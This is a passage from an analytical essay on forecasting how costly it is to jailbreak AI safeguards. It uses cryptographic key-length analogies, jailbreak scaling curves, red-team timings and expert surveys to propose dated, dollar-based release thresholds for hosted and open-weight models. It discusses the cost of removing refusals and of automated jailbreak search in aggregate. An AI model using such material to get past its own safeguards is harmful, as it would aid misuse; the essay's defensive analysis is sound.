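Another approach is to set a margin large enough that the exact cost matters less. In 2001, Lenstra and Verheul's *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* recommended encryption key lengths for decades ahead, while stating that it did "not aim to predict the future". It started from the assumption that DES, an older cipher with a 56-bit key, had been adequate for commercial use until 1982. Slides for the paper also assume by default that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every 10 years.

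The work an attacker can do then grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.5 + 1/10), or about 1.7, each year. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so keys need to grow by about 0.77 bits a year. Starting from 56 bits, 44 years of growth gives 56 + 44 × 0.77, or about 90 bits, for 2026.

Lenstra and Verheul deliberately underestimated the effort that attacks need, so that errors would lead to longer keys. They also assumed that unpublished attacks were years ahead of published ones. The Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, supported that assumption, because its makers had used a then-secret attack on MD5, an older hash function, to forge a signature. Lenstra and Verheul also warned that "a single bright idea" could defeat the whole method, as had happened to one family of ciphers in the 1980s.

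Some extrapolations in cryptography have not had a test like Walker's. The security of RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Published estimates of the cost of factoring 1024-bit numbers relied on extrapolating from 512-bit ones, but Lenstra et al. (2003) wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had properly tested how accurate this was.

AI developers can't calculate how much a added safeguard will slow an attacker, as cipher designers can when they lengthen a key. Adding ten bits to a key makes an exhaustive search take 1,024 times as long, but a developer that doubles its spending on classifiers can't know in advance whether the next jailbreak will take twice as long to find, ten times as long, or no longer than before.

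The SHA-1 forecast also had several advantages that forecasts about AI safeguards mostly lack:

| | SHA-1 | Open-weight model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target stay the same? | Yes | Yes, for each downloaded copy | Rarely for long |
| Are the best known attacks public? | Mostly | Often | Often not, because of confidentiality agreements |
| Does the main cost have a known price? | Yes, computing | Yes, computing | No, specialist labour |
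| Can anyone verify a success? | Yes, in seconds | Only with a reliable grader | Only with a reliable grader |

Open-weight models are therefore much more like SHA-1 than hosted models are. Removing refusals from one unchanged set of weights is a fixed task with a market price, so Walker's forecasting method should work about as well here as it did for SHA-1.

### Extending a trend

For hosted models, AISI's timings are the nearest thing to a trend. The time an expert needed rose from 10 minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart, a factor of 42. If it rose by the same factor every six months, a model released a year after the later one would take

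7 × 42 × 42 ≈ 12,300 hours,

or about six years of full-time work. But a straight line fits the two points just as well. It adds 6 hours and 50 minutes every six months, which gives less than 21 hours after a year. Two points can't show which is right.

Small errors in the timings also produce very large errors in the forecast. Suppose luck or the choice of expert could have made each time three times longer or shorter. Exponential growth from true times of 30 minutes and 2 hours 20 minutes gives about 51 hours a year later, while growth from 3 minutes 20 seconds and 21 hours gives about three million hours.

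Even with perfect timings, the comparison would be unreliable because the two models were different systems and the expert copied one attack but invented the other. AISI also found a tenfold difference between two recent models from different providers. Someone who tested the model with weaker safeguards in spring and the other in autumn would record a tenfold increase even if neither provider had changed anything. AISI cautions that its report "should not be read as a forecast".

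To establish a real trend, researchers would have to measure the best-protected model of each half-year by the same standard of success, with attackers of similar skill, over at least several years. Later results don't cleanly test the 12,300-hour projection. AISI's experts were still breaking leading models within hours in 2026, but the reported times were for cyber safeguards, and the projection is for biology.

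### Success after repeated attempts

Other researchers study how an attack's success grows with repeated attempts. Over 100 attempts at a request, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt has a 1% chance of working, but only about a 1% chance if each has a 0.01% chance. In a set containing both kinds of request, the attacker succeeds on most of the easier ones early, so new successes become less frequent as mostly harder ones remain.

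Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe two patterns. When the attack is weak, the share of requests still unanswered after *k* attempts is roughly

*C* × *k*^(−ν),

where *C* and ν are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law, and it falls slowly. When the attack is strong enough that even the most stubborn request has some minimum chance of yielding, the formula gains an exponential term:

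*C* × *k*^(−ν) × e^(−μ*k*)

A small Llama model under attack followed the faster pattern, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the slower one. In March 2026, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran fitted another curve, which rises with the attacker's compute and then levels off.

The choice of curve makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose 10% of requests remain unanswered after 100 attempts, and a forecaster wants to know how many attempts it would take to reduce that to 1%. A simple exponential gives 200 attempts, while a power law with ν = 0.5 gives 10,000. A curve that levels off at 90% success predicts that the attacker will never reach 1%.

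Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that part of the disagreement comes from small test sets. Once the attacker has gotten answers to nearly all the requests in a set, the curve follows the hardest one, and the chance that a single request remains unanswered falls exponentially if each attempt has the same chance of success. In Biroli's data from 400 requests, the curve became exponential later as the test set grew, as expected if the test set rather than the model were responsible. Biroli also found no fixed power law, since the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred.

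Biroli's alternative gives each request its own difficulty and describes the whole population of requests with five numbers. It successfully forecast results over a hundredfold increase in effort. Fitted to at most 100 altered versions of each request, it predicted the share of requests still unanswered after up to 10,000 versions to within a factor of about 1.2 on two small Qwen models. An earlier formula was off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9.

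But what it forecasts depends heavily on which judge decides whether an answer is harmful. One automated judge flagged 4.4% of the answers and another flagged 0.3%. When people checked a sample from one model without knowing the judges' verdicts, they considered only 14% of the first judge's flagged answers harmful, against 79% of the second's. By the first judge's count, the attacker needed about 100 attempts to break every request on the smaller Qwen model, while the curve fitted to the second judge's count implies about 20,000.

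The models were also fixed, open and small (3 to 9 billion parameters). The method doesn't cover attacks that adapt to the model's replies. Its assumption that attempts are independent fails when a provider closes accounts, because an attacker may lose access before attempt 500.

A change of safeguard is worse for the forecast, because the fitted numbers describe the old system. In Biroli's results, a typical request had about a 49% chance of success per attempt on a Qwen model before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse, and about a 1% chance on the version released afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the strength of the attack was set separately for each version, but no amount of data on the earlier version would have revealed the later figure. An attacker or a developer can therefore use scaling curves to predict what more attempts will achieve against today's system,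 which helps forecast the fixed-system cost but not the best-defended cost.

### Splitting the cost into parts

A forecaster can instead break the cost into parts and look for a trend in each. If an attack now needs *L* dollars of labour and *C* dollars of computing, its future cost is

(*D*/*M*) × (*L*/*S* + *C*/*H*)

Stronger defences multiply the work by *D*, and better attack methods divide it by *M*. AI assistance divides the remaining labour by *S*, and cheaper hardware divides the price of computing by *H*.

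Hardware has the steadiest trend, with a dollar buying about 1.4 times as much computing each year. That trend is most of what a forecaster needs for an open-weight model whose only safeguard is refusal training. Removing the refusals from Llama 2 cost under $200 in 2023, and cheaper hardware alone would lower that limit to about $73 by 2026.

Hardware prices are the easiest part of the cost to forecast, but they affect the total least when the target is a well-defended hosted model. AISI's automated attack cost $330 in fees, to which we add an invented figure of $50,000 for the specialists' labour. A year of falling hardware prices would save $94. AI that halved the labour would save $25,000, and defences that raised both costs tenfold would add about $450,000.

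Attack methods improve in jumps, as the elevenfold gain on SHA-1 shows. Even a long public record may not reveal how much of the progress came from better methods. Brent, in *Recent Progress and Prospects for Integer Factorisation Algorithms*, credits both faster computers and better algorithms for progress in factoring. AI Impacts, in *Progress in general purpose factoring*, reports that the hardware behind record factorings grew ten-thousandfold, but is unsure how much of the overall progress this explains. Jailbreaking has a much shorter record, and its targets keep changing.

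AI capability has followed a fairly regular trend, but its effect on the labour of jailbreaking is much less clear. AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, but this doesn't show how many hours such a model would save someone attacking a classifier. The capability-gap study, which first appeared as *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), links attackers' test scores to their success, but only for AI attackers using a few fixed methods. Forecasters could estimate *S* directly from a series of experiments that timed experts attacking one frozen target with and without the latest models.

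Defenders' spending has no natural trend, because it depends on companies' decisions. For example, Grok's biology safeguards improved between two releases while its other safeguards stayed weak. A forecaster who knew that a company planned to extend its biology classifiers to cybersecurity, or that a new law would require this, would probably predict attack costs better than one who knew only past costs.

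### Asking experts

When trends are this poor, an alternative is to ask experts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

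The median expert in the survey put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if mitigations were also in place, which would remove nearly 90% of the increase in risk. The mitigations described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* were closed weights for leading models, safeguards against jailbreaking, and laws requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

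The experts assumed that the safeguards were in place and didn't estimate how much effort it would take to get past them, so their result can't substitute for a forecast of attack costs. A safeguard that costs $300 to beat and one that costs $300,000 would both fit that assumption. It's also unclear from the 0.4% figure how much of the benefit comes from safeguards against jailbreaking, since DNA screening might provide most of it.

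Experts' record of forecasting AI progress in biology is also a reason for caution. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

Forecasters then made the opposite mistake about practical work. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, a few of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed, and the others had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would finish all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

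| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, who have a good record of predictions on many subjects, were the most accurate, and virologists were the least. The gap may be partly chance, since there were only 17 virologists. Still, experienced red-teamers might similarly misjudge how well novices would do against a safeguard, because they rarely see a novice try.

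The forecasters did learn from the result. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. Their estimates also moved closer together. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the experiment in 2026.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict a measurable outcome before the results were in, then showed them how far off they had been. Someone could do the same for jailbreaks by asking forecasters to predict the result of each major red-teaming exercise before it ends. Predictions for ten such exercises would be much better evidence of whether experts can forecast attack costs than another round of opinions about 2030.

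### Whether attack costs must fall

Some people would skip these methods, because they think the long-run answer is already clear. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Attackers keep the attacks they have found and go on finding more.
2. Computing gets cheaper, and attack methods improve.
3. AI increasingly supplies the skill that most attackers lack.
4. Building a model with a given capability costs less each year, so eventually someone will offer that capability without safeguards.
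5. Defenders can't raise costs as fast as these trends lower them.

If all five are true, every attack cost must eventually fall.

The accumulation of attacks is enough to forecast attack costs only if the system stays the same. When a provider replaces its model or its classifiers, many collected jailbreaks can stop working, as 0DIN's tests of successive Claude models suggest. Attackers may be able to adapt the ideas behind those jailbreaks, but that takes new work.

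Cheaper computing makes little difference where labour is the main cost, and defenders can use it too, as OpenAI did in its automated search for jailbreaks. Better attack methods also help defenders once the methods are public, because companies can train their classifiers on them. Defenders can't use either to protect weights that people have already downloaded, so the premise holds for those.

More capable AI likewise helps both attackers and defenders. The company that trains the strongest model can use it to attack and repair its own safeguards months before outsiders get access to anything comparable. But an attacker may need only one weakness that the defender missed, so the defender has to find nearly all of them. Which advantage is larger has to be measured, and the answer could change from one generation of models to the next.

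The falling cost of building models is the strongest premise. AISI accepts that this makes it increasingly difficult to protect every sufficiently capable system, and no safeguard can make an attacker pay more than the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. The main objection is that a capability may stay expensive for years if nobody releases an open model that has it, and may lose its value in the meantime. For example, a model that can break into 2026 software is much less dangerous once the software's owners have fixed the flaws.

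The claim that defenders can't keep up is the weakest of the five premises, at least for the best-protected models. The time AISI needed to break safeguards rose, and FAR.AI's search failed against two leading models after succeeding cheaply against two others. Defenders could still fall behind later, for example if customers stopped tolerating false alarms or if AI attackers improved faster than classifiers. But that would depend on the companies and technology of the time, and it doesn't follow from the other four premises.

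The argument therefore supports a confident forecast that the fixed-system cost will fall, and a fairly confident one that the lowest cost of obtaining any given capability will fall too. It gives no good reason to expect the best-defended cost to fall, because each new model can start with stronger safeguards than the last.

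## Release thresholds that allow for changing attack costs

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether its safeguards are strong enough now and decide when to check them again, even though attack costs are still hard to forecast. Three leading companies have written policies for such decisions, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign.

### What current rules ask of safeguards

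Anthropic describes attackers in the most detail. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe with known types of chemical or biological weapon. For new types of weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19, the attacker is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and help from people with recent PhDs.

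The company promises less than it recommends. It recommends safeguards strong enough that even a well-resourced team would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably, but its plan for that threat is mainly to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. For less skilled attackers, it expects to meet its recommendation but gives no guarantee, because attackers keep adapting.

Anthropic's policy contains no figure in hours or dollars. Safeguards should be "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent", and Anthropic's classifiers should be at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. A classifier that only just meets that minimum gets cheaper to break as attack methods improve. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A new jailbreak doesn't trigger an extra analysis, even if it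 greatly lowers the cost of an attack.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy very capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

OpenAI relied heavily on judgement when it decided to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Jailbreaks got past Astra's own refusals about a fifth as often as with Sol. OpenAI also retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds, began new red-teaming and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The refusal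 rates don't show how much an attacker would have to spend, and OpenAI didn't say what rate would have been too low for release. It had already announced that it would revise the framework (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. A company governance body decides whether the case is adequate, and the company revises the case after release as red-teaming results and threat models change. The threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to attackers with low to medium resources, but the framework does not specify how much effort safeguards must withstand.

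The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to setting an expiry date on the case for releasing a model. Signatories must leave a safety margin in case people circumvent their safeguards, and consider how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold. If something materially undermines that case, as a cheap new jailbreak could, they must update their report on the model.

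| | Attacker | Effort safeguards must withstand | Period of validity | Trigger for reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Named by skill and resources | No figure | None, but a Risk Report every 3–6 months | A significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI | Named by skill, in broad terms | No figure | None | New models and significant changes |
| Google DeepMind | Named by resources, in broad terms | No figure | None | New red-teaming results or threat models |
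| EU code | Left to the developer | No figure | Usually six months for a developer's most capable models | Anything that materially undermines the case for release |

AISI's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) advises developers to state which outcomes their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop. Developers should then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan how to reassess them after release, and explain why all of this is enough. The plan should specify in advance how often the developer will test and what it will do if the results are bad. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer's red team tests the safeguards continuously after release, and the developer uses each new estimate of the effort needed to evade them to update its estimate of the risk.

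Under all three company policies, the developer also assesses itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information, or when the trust that oversees the company asks for it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review of an earlier version from 2026, calls flexibility the policy's "fundamental design principle".

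### The case for release as an argument

An outsider could check a developer's case more easily if the developer set it out as a short argument:

1. The relevant attackers can spend at most *B*.
2. Breaking the safeguards costs more than *B*.
3. This will remain true until date *T*.
4. No other route to the same harmful capability is cheaper.

If all of these are true, the attackers can't get the capability before *T*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already uses this kind of argument for the risk that an AI system might act against its developer, with eight numbered claims that a reader can dispute separately. OpenAI wants similar arguments before large training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

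Evidence about the attackers' budget comes from past offenders and from threat models, such as the novice with less than $30,000 in Clymer and colleagues' example. But the person who uses a jailbreak may not be the one who found it. Anthropic's threat model for biological weapons, as the policy's changelog describes it, involves large numbers of people gaining unguarded access, which is more likely through a universal jailbreak than through stolen weights. *B* therefore has to cover the most persistent person who might share or sell a jailbreak. Stolen accounts raise the effective budget further, since the thief doesn't pay the fees.

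For the cost of breaking the safeguards, the evidence is red-teaming, and the trouble is that "costs more than *B*" can mean several things. Suppose every dollar an attacker spends has the same small chance of producing a jailbreak, and a jailbreak costs *C* on average. An attacker who spends *B* then succeeds with probability

1 − e^(−*B*/*C*)

If the average cost equals the budget, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding. The chance is 39% if the average cost is twice the budget, and 10% if it is about 9.5 times the budget. Even then, if 20 such attackers try independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds.

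Published tests can't yet support claims that strong. The unsuccessful red-teaming of Anthropic's production classifiers makes an average time to a successful attack below about 580 hours, or $58,000 at $100 an hour, unlikely. If the true average were that low, an attacker with $50,000 would have a 58% chance of success. FAR.AI's lower limit for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is $14,200, which is even weaker evidence that such an attacker would fail.

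Automated testing could make this evidence much stronger. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the company's recent bounty programmes, using eight questions and three generations of its biology classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

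A developer with such a system can search far more thoroughly before a release than a bounty programme could. But the result makes estimates in human hours less reassuring, because an attacker who built something similar wouldn't need those hours. Anthropic hasn't said what the runs cost or how much an outsider could achieve with the system. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set this goal in February hoping to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers with large teams.

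The date *T* is the hardest part to defend as a prediction. A provider that hosts its model can point to its ability to repair safeguards. Anthropic planned in 2024 to retrain its classifiers rapidly on newly discovered jailbreaks, and to adjust the model's instructions as a stopgap for jailbreaks it couldn't fix at once. OpenAI has a rapid-response team on duty 24 hours a day. Yet one public post can make an expensive attack nearly free overnight, and Anthropic's current safety roadmap says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It is more realistic to treat *T* as the date by which the developer must test again.

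The claim that no other route is cheaper depends on what other companies do. Attackers can choose among different companies' models, as Timm and colleagues warn, so the claim is probably false for any capability that Grok 4.5 or an open-weight model already has.

A developer that can no longer argue that attackers lack the capability can still argue that its own release adds little to the danger, which Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis. This argument gets stronger as other companies' safeguards get worse, so if every developer relied on it, each could justify releasing a weakly protected model by pointing to the others' weak safeguards.

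The policies of both leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, allow for the marginal argument. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if it slowed down alone, less careful companies might take the lead. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic limits its use of the argument. If marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the Risk Report, and the company must acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant.

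### A hosted model and a $50,000 attacker

The margin rule for open-weight models, budget × (yearly factor)^years, also applies to hosted models. The period may be years for open weights, but a hosted model's safeguards only have to last until the provider's next round of testing and repair.

Suppose the attacker has $50,000. Nobody has measured how fast attack costs fall on an unchanged hosted system, so the table uses three assumed rates. The slowest, a factor of 1.4 a year, is roughly what cheaper hardware alone would produce. Costs might fall by a factor of 4 a year if attack methods also improve steadily, or by a factor of 20 if AI takes over most of the specialist work.

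| Time until the next full test | Costs fall 1.4× a year | Costs fall 4× a year | Costs fall 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $54,000 | $71,000 | $106,000 |
| 6 months | $59,000 | $100,000 | $224,000 |
| 1 year | $70,000 | $200,000 | $1 million |
| 3 years | $137,000 | $3.2 million | $400 million |

The fastest rate of decline requires about twice the starting cost of the slowest at three months, and nearly 3,000 times as much at three years. A developer that doesn't know how fast costs are falling can therefore gain more from testing frequently than from estimating the rate more accurately.

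These are average costs, and they fall to $50,000 by the end of the period, when the attacker would have a 63% chance of success. To keep that chance at 10%, every figure has to be about 9.5 times as high, which raises the six-month requirement at the middle rate from $100,000 to about $950,000.

The same rule gives an expiry date for a safeguard whose cost the developer has already estimated. If an attack costs *C* today and costs fall by a factor of *f* each year, the cost reaches *B* after

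ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *f* years

For an attack that costs $120,000 today, that is about 2.6 years at the slowest rate, 7.6 months at the middle rate and 3.5 months at the fastest. If each of Anthropic's Risk Reports included a full new test of the safeguards, the interval of three to six months between reports would be short enough at the middle rate but possibly too long at the fastest.

The margin protects only against a gradual decline in attack costs. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, protection depends on how quickly the developer blocks it. If this happens twice a year and each jailbreak works for ten days, attackers have about 20 days of cheap access a year, split into two periods. Someone who needs 60 answers for a weapons project and can get three a day would have half of them when the first jailbreak is blocked, while a hacker who needs help with a single software flaw could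 finish on the first afternoon. Developers can therefore rely more on patching to stop long projects than short ones.

When the margin is too small, the developer can also delay the release or restrict it. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

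### Why open weights need a different threshold

The developer of an open-weight model makes the release decision only once, because it can't fix or recall the copies afterward. The period in the margin rule is therefore the whole time the capability remains dangerous.

If that is three years, the bottom row of the table applies, and an attack has to cost at least $137,000 to $400 million on release day, depending on the rate. Refusal training, which cost less than $200 to remove from Llama 2, falls below the threshold at every rate. Filtered training data does better, but most of the $100 to $184,000 range for the *Deep Ignorance* models is too low even at the slowest rate. A model with public weights therefore has to be safe mainly because it lacks the dangerous capability, or because attackers can already get the capability elsewhere.

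The ability to withdraw a hosted model helps only if the provider notices the misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rates misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, on the grounds that small-scale misuse will probably happen and be discovered before large-scale misuse does. This is plausible for cyberattacks, which victims often report. It is less reassuring for biological weapons, because the first visible misuse might be the attack itself. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that a provider can cut off access within hours, but also that governments and companies may disagree about which jailbreaks justify doing so.

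### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and its partners published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026 partly to settle such disagreements. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

| Score | What it measures | High if | Low if |
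|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | It greatly speeds up experts or produces expert-level work, with severe consequences | Attackers could already do the same thing |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | It works on many | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | The model does most of the work | The user needs advanced skill with AI models |
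| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get hold of the jailbreak | It is public, or easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work |

A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Otherwise, the sum sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

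Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a very widely used piece of software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would be serious. A jailbreak that gets a present-day model to find the same flaw rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects it and the attacker gains nothing new.

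Anthropic uses the same reasoning to decide what to block. Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to stop it from finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. They are more permissive about flaws that other models can find, because defenders benefit from finding and fixing those.

Discoverability is closely related to discovery cost, and ease of weaponization to cost of use. A jailbreak's severity therefore rises as attack costs fall and drops as public tools improve, so an old rating can be too low or too high. The draft gives a discoverability score of zero to a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. It doesn't specify how to score a confidential jailbreak that is easy to find, even though someone else might post it the next day.

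A baseline that moves with the market creates a larger problem, because it can hide danger that several companies add together. Suppose five companies release models that can all find the same dangerous kind of flaw, and all five are easy to jailbreak. Each company could rate its own jailbreak CJS-0 because the other four models offer the same help, although attackers had no such tool two years earlier. Anthropic's policy avoids this in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which measures how much a model helps compared with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A moving baseline is useful for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, but a fixed one better measures how much danger AI has added overall.

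### What the delay is worth

AISI argues that imperfect safeguards are useful because they give governments and defenders an adaptation buffer. The buffer ends when attackers can first get the capability easily, either because someone breaks the safeguards or because an unprotected model catches up. If an open model will match the capability in six months, safeguards that last two months give a two-month buffer, and safeguards that last three years give the same six-month buffer as safeguards that last six months.

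At the recent pace of open models in cybersecurity, a threshold based on six or seven months covers most of the buffer that safeguards can provide. A longer period matters only if open models take longer than usual to catch up.

The value of the buffer depends on what defenders do with it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary. Suppose defenders use the new models to fix half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two months. Half would still be exposed after a two-month buffer, and an eighth after a six-month one. But OpenAI also lists problems that have persisted for decades, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, and a system that nobody maintains will be just as exposed after six months. In biology, a buffer of a few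 months may achieve much less, because new vaccines and better screening of DNA orders usually take longer.

Sceptics reply that safeguards on the best models matter little while attackers can use weaker ones. Cisco's files include a hacker who was refused by one model and finished the job on another, which supports this view, as do FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them.

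Which of them is right depends on the capability. The sceptics are right about writing a phishing email or a basic piece of malware, where better safeguards on one more model would change little. In government tests, the strongest closed models could take full control of a program through flaws in Chrome's software and Kimi K3 could not, so safeguards on a few hosted models provide most of the protection against that kind of attack. A shared minimum such as FAR.AI's standard would help in the cases between, where several hosted models have a capability but only some have safeguards against its misuse.

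Another objection is that a threshold like $50,000 looks more precise than the estimates behind it. Those estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten, yet a company might treat a result of $51,000 as proof of safety. Anthropic removed a numerical margin from its policy in 2024 for a related reason. The first version had called for a sixfold buffer between a model's tested scale and the point at which it might become dangerous, but the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

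The objection is a good reason to use coarse thresholds, such as $5,000, $50,000 and $500,000, and to publish a range for each estimate, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers altogether. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" is no more accurate than "$50,000, give or take a factor of ten", and only the dollar estimate could be proved wrong by a later test. A developer can also use a rough number to decide when to retest, where an error would do much less harm than in a decision to publish weights.

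### How to word a claim that a safeguard will last

"Our safeguards are robust" can't expire, because it never specified what would count as failure. A usable claim names the attacker, the effort, the harm and the dates, and commits the developer to a response. For an imaginary hosted model, it might read:

> From March 1 to August 31, 2027, an attacker with ordinary accounts, public tools and $50,000 for labour and fees has less than a 50% chance of finding a jailbreak that gets real answers to at least 75% of our 72 test requests about biological weapons. We assume attack costs fall by no more than a factor of 4 a year. This claim expires on August 31, or earlier if anyone publishes such a jailbreak or we change the model or its safeguards. If it expires before we complete a new test, we will restrict access to the model's advanced biology abilities.

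The developer can work out how much testing would support this claim. For the attacker to have an even chance on August 31, a jailbreak must cost an average of $50,000/ln 2, or about $72,000, that day. Because costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, the average on March 1 must be twice that, about $144,000. At $100 an hour, that is 1,440 hours of work. To rule out an average below 1,440 hours with 95% confidence, red-teamers would have to work about three times as long, or roughly 4,300 hours, without finding a jailbreak.

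That is a little less than the estimated 4,720 hours that outsiders spent on Anthropic's first prototype, so a large company could do that much testing. Reducing the attacker's chance of success from 50% to 10% would take about 28,000 hours of human testing, which would be practical only with automation. The red-teamers also have to be as productive as the attackers described in the claim.

The claim omits other models on purpose. If the developer also wants to say that attackers can't get this help anywhere, it needs a separate sentence that names the hosted and open-weight models it compared and gives the date of the comparison. That sentence might become false before the original claim does, since a rival could release a model that provides the same help.

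The developer of an open-weight model could use most of the same wording, but it can't promise to restrict access. It would have to state the cost of restoring the blocked capability by further training, how long it expects that cost to stay above the attacker's budget, and what it expects will protect people after that.
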